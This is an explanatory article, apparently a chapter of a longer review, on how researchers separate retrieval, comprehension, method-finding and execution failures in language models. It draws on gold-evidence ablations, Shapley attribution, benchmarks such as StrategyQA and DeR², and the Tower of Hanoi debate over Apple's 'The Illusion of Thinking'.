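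Giving a later stage correct input can also make the result worse if that stage handles the input badly. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a program that captioned photographs in three steps. One component listed the objects it detected, a second wrote possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best. Human workers corrected each component's output in turn. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the second component rated a bear with glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. The three components really were separate programs, so the correction did not change how the second one worked and only exposed a weakness that the original mistake had hidden.

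Models that think at length before they answer are also harder to diagnose. Fu and colleagues treat this thinking as a separate variable from the reasoning the model writes out, since a researcher can replace either one and leave the other alone. If a reasoning model receives a gold trace in its prompt and then thinks for several pages, the researcher has controlled only the prompt, and the model may still have solved the problem itself.

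### A graded series of conditions

To separate retrieval from inference, a researcher has to supply them separately, for example by giving the model progressively more of the solution. The table shows such a series for the Easter egg mystery, in which the reader has to work out that Lizzie has the golden egg. Starting with the quoted clues, each condition includes everything in the one above it.

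| Condition | Text added to the story | What a rise over the previous row suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | – | – |
| Unrelated text | A passage about something else | An effect of extra text as such |
| Clues, quoted | The sentences that place the egg and each child | The model had missed relevant facts |
| Clues, explained | "Karla warned Lizzie about the oak's branches, so Lizzie was near the oak" | It had misread them or lacked background knowledge |
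| Method | "Rule out every child who stayed away from the oak" | It had not found the line of argument |
| Argument without conclusion | "Cole, Rachel, Justin and Anna all stayed away from the oak" | It had not carried the argument out |
| Full solution | "So Lizzie has the egg" | It had not drawn the conclusion |

If most of the gain appears when the model receives the quoted clues, the main problem was retrieval. If the score hardly changes until the model receives the method or the argument, the model had the facts but could not reason from them. Errors that remain after the model receives the full solution point to problems with reading, instructions or answer format, or to a faulty question.

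Gu and colleagues ran two of these steps on their detective puzzles. Giving GPT-4 Turbo the key clues recovered 19% of its failures, and giving it the answer recovered 98%. This suggests that finding the clues was a small part of the difficulty, but the 34-point score difference between the two conditions could arise at any stage from understanding the clues to naming the culprit. Running the intermediate conditions would show how much of it arises at each stage.

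A longer series needs more questions, because each step is smaller than the whole gain and harder to distinguish from noise. Seven conditions also allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5% level about one of those would look significant even if no condition had any effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores at once, with a term for each question's difficulty, and corrects for the number of comparisons. The method compares several language models on shared questions, but it would work equally well for several conditions given to one model.

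### Why the order matters

A graded series adds the materials in one particular order, and the credit each receives may depend on that order. Using more questions can't fix this. Suppose a researcher can supply evidence, a plan, or both, and gets the following scores (the numbers are invented).

| | No plan | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 40% | 45% |
| Evidence | 50% | 80% |

Two people testing the same model on the same questions can reach different diagnoses if they add the evidence and the plan in a different order. The one who adds the evidence first sees the score rise by 10 points, then by another 30 with the plan, and concludes that the model's main problem is reasoning. The other sees a rise of 5 points from the plan, then 35 from the evidence, and concludes that the main problem is finding information.

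The reason is that many questions need both kinds of help, and whichever kind is added second gets all the credit for them. Suppose help never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Out of 100 questions, the model then solves 40 alone, 10 more with evidence only and 5 more with a plan only. If these are 15 different questions, another 25 need both. If the 5 that the plan fixes are among the 10 that the evidence fixes, then 30 need both. We can't tell which from the averages, but we could from a table of individual answers.

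One way to divide the credit is to average over the orders. The evidence then receives (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points and the plan (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5, which add up to the full gain of 40. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In general, if *N* is the set of materials and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model receives the materials in *S*, material *i* receives

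φ(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the materials in *S* come before *i*.

The calculation needs a score for every combination of materials, so each new material doubles the number of conditions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Who's the MVP?* on AI agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a weak model in all four modules, then tested all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with a stronger one.

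An average over orders can hide effects in opposite directions. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tools and planning instructions, on questions that require several facts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a self-reflection prompt had a Shapley value of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to no effect. But adding the prompt to tools alone reduced the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. Adding it to tools and structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271 in the first run, but that benefit almost disappeared over ten runs.

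The example also doesn't prove that finding evidence and planning are entangled inside the model. The two materials together add 25 points more than the sum of their separate effects, but separate stages can also produce a surplus. If every question requires both stages and the model's failures at each are independent, the success rates multiply. The score without help would then be 0.50 × 0.45 / 0.80, or 28%, and the surplus would still be 13 points. The actual score of 40% is higher, which could mean that the model tends to fail at both stages on the same questions, or that success at one helps with the other. Henson's *A comment on Sternberg (2011)* argues more broadly that in brain experiments, once measurements and processes may be nonlinear, neither additive nor interacting effects show whether two processes are separate.

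The interaction between corrections may be modest in practice. In the captioning study by Nushi and colleagues, people found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting only the detector added 10.2 points, only the caption writer 1.5, and only the final chooser 15.8, for a total of 27.5. Correcting all three together added 29.1. The final chooser produced the largest gain, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. But workers corrected the chooser by picking the caption themselves, so this gain resembles the effect of a gold trace that includes the answer.

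Which figure to use depends on the decision. In the invented example, a developer who can improve only the search tool should expect to gain at most 10 points, since the model will still have no plan. If a better planner is already in place, the same improvement could add 35 points. The Shapley value of 22.5 matches neither situation, so a researcher who reports it should also publish the four scores used to calculate it.

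## Does the model fail to find and understand the information, or to reason from it?

The simplest test gives the model only the evidence and leaves the reasoning to it. Researchers ran this test before models could write useful reasoning, and one early version also gave the model a plan for using the evidence.

### Evidence and plans in StrategyQA

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions whose wording mostly does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. One example is whether the President of Mexico can vote in New Mexico primaries. For each question, a crowd worker wrote a decomposition, a plan made up of smaller questions. The smaller questions in this example are (1) what citizenship New Mexico requires of voters, (2) what citizenship Mexico requires of its president, and (3) whether the answers to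 (1) and (2) are the same. Workers then matched the factual steps with Wikipedia paragraphs.

Geva and colleagues used RoBERTa, which outputs only yes or no, and trained a separate version for each condition. Always giving the more common answer scores 53.9% on the 490 test questions. Human experts with access to Wikipedia scored 87% on a sample of 100.

| Material given with the question | Accuracy |
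|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6% |
| Paragraphs found by searching with the question | 63.6% |
| Paragraphs found by searching with the gold decomposition | 62.0% |
| Gold paragraphs | 70.7% |
| Gold paragraphs and the last step of the decomposition, unfilled | 65.2% |
| Gold paragraphs and the last step, with earlier answers filled in | 72.0% |

Giving the model gold paragraphs raised its score by 7.1 points, which removed about a fifth of its failures. It still failed on 29% of the questions, but these may not all be reasoning errors, because some of the evidence was incomplete. When experts checked the paragraphs that one worker had chosen for each of 100 questions, they found enough evidence for 79. Combining the choices of several workers raised the figure to about 88%.

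The 62.0% result comes from using the plan only as a search aid. Searching with the gold decomposition instead of the question raised the share of gold paragraphs among the top ten results from 17% to 28%. Accuracy did not improve, probably because most of the evidence was still missing. The search tool matched words and often failed on synonyms, so this comparison reflects the tool's limits more than the model's reasoning.

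The last two rows use the same paragraphs and plan, and differ only in the intermediate answers. In the unfilled version, the model received the paragraphs and a final step such as "Is #2 the same as #1?". Geva and colleagues mention no other input, so the model may not have known that the question was about voting. This would explain why it did worse than with the paragraphs alone. In the filled version, another model answered the earlier steps, and its answers, including the wrong ones, replaced placeholders such as #1 and #2. The 72.0% therefore does not measure how well the model performs the last step when all the earlier answers are correct.

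The score with both the plan and the gold paragraphs is only 1.3 points above the score with the paragraphs alone. That is less than the standard error of a score on 490 questions, which is about two points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the plan helped once the model had the evidence. The experiment also doesn't include the plan without any paragraphs, so we can't tell whether the plan would have raised the score more if it had been added first.

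### Concepts, documents and distractors in DeR²

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* applies a similar design to much stronger models and to research-level science. Its benchmark, DeR², comes from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, an open research community. PhD students wrote the questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each question, they supplied a short answer, a chain of reasoning, and a list of the concepts, theorems and formulas that the reasoning needs. They also collected documents that contain these concepts, and distractor documents on the same topic that do not. Each question has 6.5 documents on average, and none may state the answer.

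Each of 14 models answered the questions under four conditions. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, scored highest in all four.

| Material given with the question | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 71.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9% | 71.4% |
| Gold concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% |

The paper attributes the 12.5-point gap between the last two rows to trouble extracting and using concepts from documents, and the 11.7-point gap between the middle rows to distractors. Distractors barely lowered GPT-5.2's score, but it gained as much as the average model when given a list of the concepts. The list saves the model some reading, and it also hints at the method by showing which ideas matter.

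Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with no documents. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, fell from 64.2% to 53.7%. The paper attributes the drop to models abandoning a workable argument from their own knowledge and then failing to build a new one from the documents.

Part of the apparent retrieval loss may simply come from text the models never received. Some models could not take in a full set of documents, so the researchers cut long inputs to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. Many theoretical papers are longer than that, so the cut could have removed a theorem the model needed. If the limit applied to all the documents joined together, adding distractors would also have caused relevant text to be cut.

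The way the annotators selected questions affects the scores too. They tried each question three times with the concepts and three times without, on a calibration model such as DeepSeek-R1. To pass, a question had to defeat the model every time without the concepts. With them, the model had to succeed at least once and fail at least once. If the model's chance of success with the concepts is *p*, the question passes this second test with probability

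1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*).

That is 75% when *p* is 0.5, 27% when *p* is 0.9, and zero when the model always succeeds. The rule therefore tends to remove questions where missing knowledge was the only obstacle. We think the average error rate of 24.6% with gold concepts is a poor guide to how often models fail to reason from concepts they have, because some of that error comes from how the annotators selected questions.

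An exception to the rule widens the gap that the benchmark reports as retrieval loss. Annotators could keep a question that the model always solved with the concepts if it failed at least twice with the documents, which selects for questions that are easy with concepts and hard with documents.

The test without concepts was meant to exclude questions that models can answer from memory, yet the 14 models answered more than half of the remaining questions with no help. The test gave the calibration model only three attempts, and it would fail all three 34% of the time on a question it solves 30% of the time. Newer models may also have seen the source papers in training, or they may be able to derive the concepts themselves. When a model can already answer a question, documents can only lower its score, so averages over all questions combine these losses with any gains on the questions it missed.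 It would be cleaner to report each model's results separately for the questions it missed on its own.

The paper also sorted the errors of five models, using another model as the grader. With the concepts supplied, the average counts per model were:

- 9.2 for a missing core concept
- 8.4 for an error in the reasoning process
- 3.8 for misunderstanding or misusing a concept
- 0.4 for a numerical or formal error.

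The paper calls the remaining failures "predominantly procedural", but in these counts missing concepts are slightly more common than reasoning errors. The counts are also puzzling because the researchers describe labelling 50 wrong answers per model and condition, with at least one label each, but the counts add up to only about 22.

A concept counts as "missing" if the model didn't use it in its reasoning, even if it was in the prompt. According to the grader, the five models used about 69% of the necessary concepts when they were given the full list. With the list, a model doesn't have to search through documents, but it still has to recognise where each concept applies. Failing to do that could count as a failure of comprehension or of inference.

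### When searching beats ideal evidence

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) found in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* that all eleven models they tested scored higher when searching for evidence than when given gold evidence. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers with the help of documents from a search. Researchers often treat the score with gold evidence as a ceiling. On that view, if a model gets 70% of questions right with ideal evidence, a better search tool should not take it above 70%.

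The benchmark has 1,186 chemistry questions, each requiring the model to link one to four facts. In the gold condition, the model received all the paragraphs used to write the question. These are short, about 188 tokens (words or pieces of words) per fact. In the iterative condition, the model had to search. It first received ten passages for the original question. It could then write a partial answer and a new query, and repeat this for up to five searches in total.

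Astaraki and colleagues later tested three of the models with a prompt that contained the gold paragraphs and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | No evidence | Gold evidence | Gold evidence, step by step | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 37.2% | 69.1% | – | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (standard) | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
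| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The added condition explains most of the surprising result. With gold evidence, GPT-4o wrote about ten tokens on average, little more than the answer itself. When it reasoned over the same paragraphs first, its score rose by almost 22 points, closing 85% of the gap to iterative search. Reasoning first closed about 80% of the gap for the two versions of Claude. The original comparison had therefore given the models ideal evidence but, in GPT-4o's case, almost no opportunity to reason from it. Del and Fishel's models had the same limitation when they received the mystery solutions.

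A gap of three or four points remains. Astaraki and colleagues argue that it comes from alternating between search and reasoning, not merely from writing more. They note that standard Claude wrote more when reasoning over the gold paragraphs (910 tokens) than during iterative search (715), yet scored lower. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. For example, the searches may have found passages that state a fact more plainly than the gold paragraph does. The remaining gaps are also only about two standard errors each, if we treat the scores as independent.

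Mistral Large scored just 2.7 points higher with iterative search than with the gold paragraphs. It solved 13.8% of the questions only through iterative search, but it failed on about another 11% that it had solved with the gold paragraphs.

A gold-evidence score would be a true upper bound only if the model made the best possible use of the evidence, and the experiment is meant to test how well it does so. The score also depends on the prompt, the order of the paragraphs and the room for intermediate work, so it is better treated as the result of one way of presenting correct information. In this experiment, a different instruction with the same paragraphs changed the score by up to 22 points.

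Astaraki and colleagues also examined the runs with iterative search, using only questions that each model had answered incorrectly without evidence. Accuracy averaged 77.9% when the searches had found something on every necessary fact and 49.2% when they had missed at least one. Harder questions probably also lead to worse searches, so the missing facts don't account for the whole difference. The models still answered about half of the questions correctly when the evidence was incomplete, presumably by filling the gap from memory.

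Among wrong answers, 87.3% came from runs whose retrieved passages contained the right answer or the claim supporting it. Astaraki and colleagues call this composition failure and interpret it as a weakness in reasoning. That may be too strong, because a run can collect dozens of passages full of chemical names, and nothing may mark the right one as the answer. When they considered only runs that had found every necessary fact, the rate was still 58.6%.

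### When the evidence is present but the prompt is long

Adding documents to a prompt also lengthens it, and length alone can lower a score. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, a strict test of whether the models could still find them.

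With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recited the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, about as many as with the short versions. Yet its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues then tried to rule out distraction by the irrelevant text. They replaced it with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. When they moved the facts after the spaces, next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20%. Finally, they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that it could process only the facts and the question, and only the distance between them changed. Llama's score fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU, and from 97% to 47% on a simple task of adding three variables from a list.

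In one example of these errors, the model was given *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46, and had to find *x*₃. After 25,000 blank spaces, it correctly wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of *x*₂ and could not answer.

By the usual definitions this is an inference failure, because the model had just restated the facts. But Du and colleagues fixed most such errors by changing how the model received those facts. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model recite the relevant facts from a long prompt, then gave it only the recited text and the question in a new, short prompt. On arithmetic word problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. The model could find the facts, and it could reason from them in a short prompt, but it often failed when it had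 to do both in a long one.

This is a problem for any diagnosis that multiplies the success rates of separate stages. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU questions perfectly and answered 62.8% of the short versions correctly. If the stages were independent, it would have scored about 61% on the long versions, but it scored below 50%. A model that can recite a fact on request may still not use it when solving a problem.

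Larger models lost less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's score fell by one point on MMLU and seven on the word problems. These models are old, so the size of the effect in current ones is unclear. Added length may explain some of the harm from distractors in DeR², but it probably doesn't explain the weak gold-evidence scores in the chemistry experiment, where even four facts took up only about 750 tokens.

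### Separating perception from reasoning

Comprehension is easier to isolate when the information is a picture, because researchers can give the model a correct description of it. Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?* with PuzzleVQA, a set of 2,000 puzzles about patterns of colours, numbers, shapes and sizes. Without the description or a list of answers to choose from, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66.3%, GPT-4o 46.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 38.6%.

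When all three models received correct descriptions of the puzzles, o1 still outperformed the other two by 18 to 20%. The descriptions would have closed this gap if the models had differed only in how well they perceived the puzzles. Toh and colleagues conclude that perception was o1's main weakness, while the other two also had trouble working out the rule behind a pattern.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion about puzzles in the style of ARC, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. They had a model describe each image separately, so that no description could reveal a pattern across images. A model then solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. The descriptions are not gold material because models wrote them and they could contain mistakes.

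GPT-4o's own descriptions raised its score on Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, from 8.1% to 20.1%. The effect was much larger when a weak model received descriptions from a stronger one. On ACRE, a benchmark about which objects make a board light up, the results were:

| Who described the images | Who solved the puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
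| GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| Nobody | GPT-4o | 93.0% |

On ACRE, most of the difference between the two models came from how well they read the images. This was not the case on PuzzleVQA, perhaps because its puzzles require more reasoning after the images have been read. The share of failures due to perception depends on both the benchmark and the model.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Some of these reasoning errors were probably there before but weren't counted, because an earlier perception error came first. So although 89% of the original errors were perceptual, perfect perception wouldn't necessarily fix 89% of the failures.

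They attribute the entire gain from a model's own descriptions to better perception, which we think goes too far. Writing a description also gives the model an extra round of processing and turns the picture into words, which may be easier to compare. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports that models perform much better on a text version of a visual task than on the image, and attributes the problem to "visual-to-symbolic translation rather than logical inference". Whether this translation counts as perception or reasoning is partly a matter of definition.

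Comparing a model's description of a puzzle with a correct one also doesn't establish whether the model failed at perception or at reasoning. *VRIQ* (2026) makes this comparison for models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and calculates how often they answer correctly after an accurate description. It presents the results as diagnostic signals, not as a causal separation of perception from reasoning. One reason for caution is that a reasoning model may work on the puzzle internally before it writes the description.

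Researchers can also give a model the part of an image that contains the answer, the visual equivalent of a gold passage. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models given the correct crop, marked by humans, scored only 68.0%. The paper attributes the remaining errors to limits in recognition and reasoning. In its example, the crop clearly shows four orange structures but the model counts three, which we would call a failure to read the picture.

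In a similar experiment in *LOCI* (2026), most of the failures with correct crops had another cause, which was ambiguous labels in the dataset. A model called a handbag "pale pink" and added that it could be off-white, but the only accepted answer was "white". Other failures were real mistakes, such as concluding that a motorcycle was on the right side of the street because it was behind a person who was. Errors that remain when a model has the right evidence can therefore have different causes, and someone has to read them to tell which.

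### Retrieval inside the chain of thought

In all these experiments, the researcher supplies the information before the model starts to reason. But a model that reasons at length also produces intermediate results, which it has to find again when it needs them. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to carry out long computations in text. The problems come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, but the model has to work out the result for a specific input instead of writing a program.

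The paper's clearest case is an exercise called Two Sum. The model receives a list of numbers and a target, and must give the positions of two numbers that add up to the target. A standard solution uses only subtractions and lookups. It goes through the list, subtracts each number from the target, and checks whether the result appeared earlier in the list.

QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, became less accurate as the list grew and failed completely at 1,000 numbers. Ding and colleagues found that 98% of the equations they extracted from its reasoning were correct, so arithmetic was not the main problem. In one run, QwQ needed a number to add to −29,780 to make 1,973. It correctly calculated 31,753 but declared that number absent from the list, although it was at position 156 and QwQ had written it down earlier in its reasoning. In other runs, it skipped an entry and gave every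 later number the wrong position.

The same weakness appeared across the benchmark. Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 to inspect QwQ's wrong answers and found retrieval failures in 71.1% of them and backtracking failures in 89.2%. In a backtracking failure, the model did not explore alternatives properly or kept repeating the same check. Many answers had both types of failure, and neither figure is the share of errors that fixing one type would remove. The definition of retrieval failure is broad, since it includes forgetting an earlier conclusion and misreading the original input, which other schemes would count as a comprehension failure.

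Long inputs are not the main cause of the failures. GPT-5 scored 84.2% on the easiest of the benchmark's three levels and 27.8% on the hardest (33.6% with more reasoning effort), but the median input on the hardest level is only about 2,700 tokens. Quadrupling Qwen3-8B's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, changed its scores by at most 0.3 points.

A small, constant chance of error at each step doesn't explain the decline. The reference programs execute a median of about 1,200 lines on the easiest level and 30,700 on the middle one. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every line, its score of 84.2% on the easiest level would imply about 1% on the middle level, but it scored 48.3%. The model must often use fewer steps than the program, or avoid or repair mistakes along the way. Ding and colleagues removed problems that strong models could reliably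 solve, to exclude shortcuts, but they acknowledge that some guessing and heuristic solutions remain. They estimate that the hardest level would require at least a million tokens of reasoning, far beyond what the tested models could do, so successes there probably depend on shortcuts.

Two Sum also shows why gold evidence can't fully separate retrieval from reasoning. Most of the mistakes are failed lookups, but the whole list is in the prompt from the start, so supplying gold evidence would add nothing, and a researcher might classify every failure as one of reasoning. A more informative test would give QwQ a table of all the correct subtraction results and ask it only to find the matching pair. If it still failed on long lists, the problem would be retrieval, even though the error first appeared in the middle of a chain of thought.

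## Does the model fail to find a method, or to carry it out?

When QwQ failed Two Sum on long lists, it was following a sensible method but lost track of where it was. Putting the method in the prompt and leaving every step to the model tests directly for this kind of failure. Puzzles suit the test because a few lines can state a complete method without revealing any of the answer.

### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

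The best-known experiment of this kind is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

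The standard algorithm is recursive, so it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and moves the *n* − 1 disks onto the largest disk.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings, and a smaller model derived from R1. They ran each puzzle size 25 times per model and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked the list of moves. One illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

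The reasoning models solved small puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and scored close to zero beyond that. The researchers then added the recursive algorithm to the prompt as pseudocode, with a reminder to keep track of which disk is on top of each peg. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

They had expected the algorithm to help, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one. They concluded that reasoning models are limited in carrying out and checking logical steps, as well as in discovering a strategy.

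Critics raised another possible explanation for the zero gain. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models probably knew the algorithm before the prompt gave it to them. Whether they remembered it or read it in the prompt, the models still failed to carry it out.

The objection limits how far the result generalises, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. Red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. With four checkers of each colour, the solution takes only 24 moves, but models already failed. Again, giving them an algorithm made no real difference.

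We think this second test is weaker than the first. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, but with the Checker Jumping pseudocode the model has to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so it still has to search for the solution. A model that fails with this help may have failed either to find the right moves or to carry them out.

### What the replies tested

Lawsen (2025) published a critical comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. Lawsen is the only listed author. According to a note, Anthropic's Claude Opus did enough of the work to be first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it. Claude also did most of the writing, according to the acknowledgements.

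In the comment, Lawsen argues that the models ran into output length limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for the full solution with 12 disks. In the first version, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, then corrected the estimate after readers pointed out that they don't. The corrected limit is too high to explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen therefore suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites someone else's replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

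Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end of the list, whereas stopping early would only leave the list incomplete. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, within roughly the first 100 of 1,023. In their revised paper, they also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks to avoid the length problem.

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves, but the same few lines of code work for any number of disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but gives neither a score nor the number of trials, and notes in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for strong statistics.

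The result is easy to believe, but it concerns a different ability, because the model supplies the method and a computer carries it out. If the models can write the algorithm, they weren't failing for lack of it, which supports the view that they failed to carry it out. Much of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen concludes that the models' reasoning is intact, while Shojaee and colleagues count the accurate execution of steps as part of reasoning.

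Sprague and colleagues had already made the same swap more systematically, on mathematical word problems and logic questions. Their models first wrote a plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered at once or worked through the plan step by step, or an external program executed it. Answering at once from the plan gave little of the benefit of chain of thought on many datasets. Working through the steps gave most of it, and the external program did better still in most settings. The models wrote their own plans, which could be wrong, so using the external program removes errors in execution but not in planning, the opposite of what supplying an algorithm does.

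Lawsen's third objection was about River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be left with someone else's agent. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the original paper marked models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They note that most models already fail with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

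*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no single answer had to be long. In ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and did worse. They had trouble with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

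Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the structure of the puzzle, not the length of the output. Their experiment makes a hard limit on output an unlikely cause, but the number of moves could still matter, because dividing 255 moves among many prompts leaves 255 chances to make a mistake. Splitting them up may also make each move harder, because the model has to work out from a half-finished position where it is in the recursion. The researchers did not supply the algorithm, so we can't tell whether including it in every prompt would have helped.

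On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the Apple results suggested. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. A model can therefore carry out a long sequence of moves when the pattern is simple enough.

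### Why a small error rate is enough

A model can know a method, follow it almost perfectly, and still fail nearly every long puzzle. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *H* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times, or *p*ᴴ. To find the length of task that it completes with a success rate *s*, we set

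*p*ᴴ = *s*

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call *H* the horizon length. A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has a horizon of about 693 steps at a 50% success rate (0.6931 / 0.0010005). It would solve a nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, more than half the time, but a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³).

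| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | close to 0 | 2% | 66% |

Improvements can therefore look small on short tests but matter a great deal on long tasks, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title. When *p* is close to 1, the horizon at 50% is approximately 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point on a one-step test but extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

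The formula also predicts a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve about 81% with one more disk, 43% with three more and 3% with five more. The model's accuracy per move stays the same, but on a graph the drop looks like a critical size beyond which the model can't reason.

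DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with the same accuracy per move on eight-disk and nine-disk puzzles. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves implies about 99.3% accuracy per move, which would give a success rate of about 3% with nine disks. At that rate, around 25 runs would often include no successes.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that the errors come from models choosing each token partly at random. They ran R1 with that randomness turned off, and it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most likely token can still make mistakes that add up over a long solution.

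Another of their findings fits the formula less well. If the chance of error were the same at every move, a model would get equally far, on average, before its first mistake in a ten-disk and a twelve-disk puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking got past 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. Puzzle size seems to affect the model's accuracy even on early moves.

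### Supplying both the plan and the knowledge

The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward test of execution because the algorithm takes some effort to follow. At each step, the model has to know which disk the recursion would move next. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves the model almost nothing to decide.

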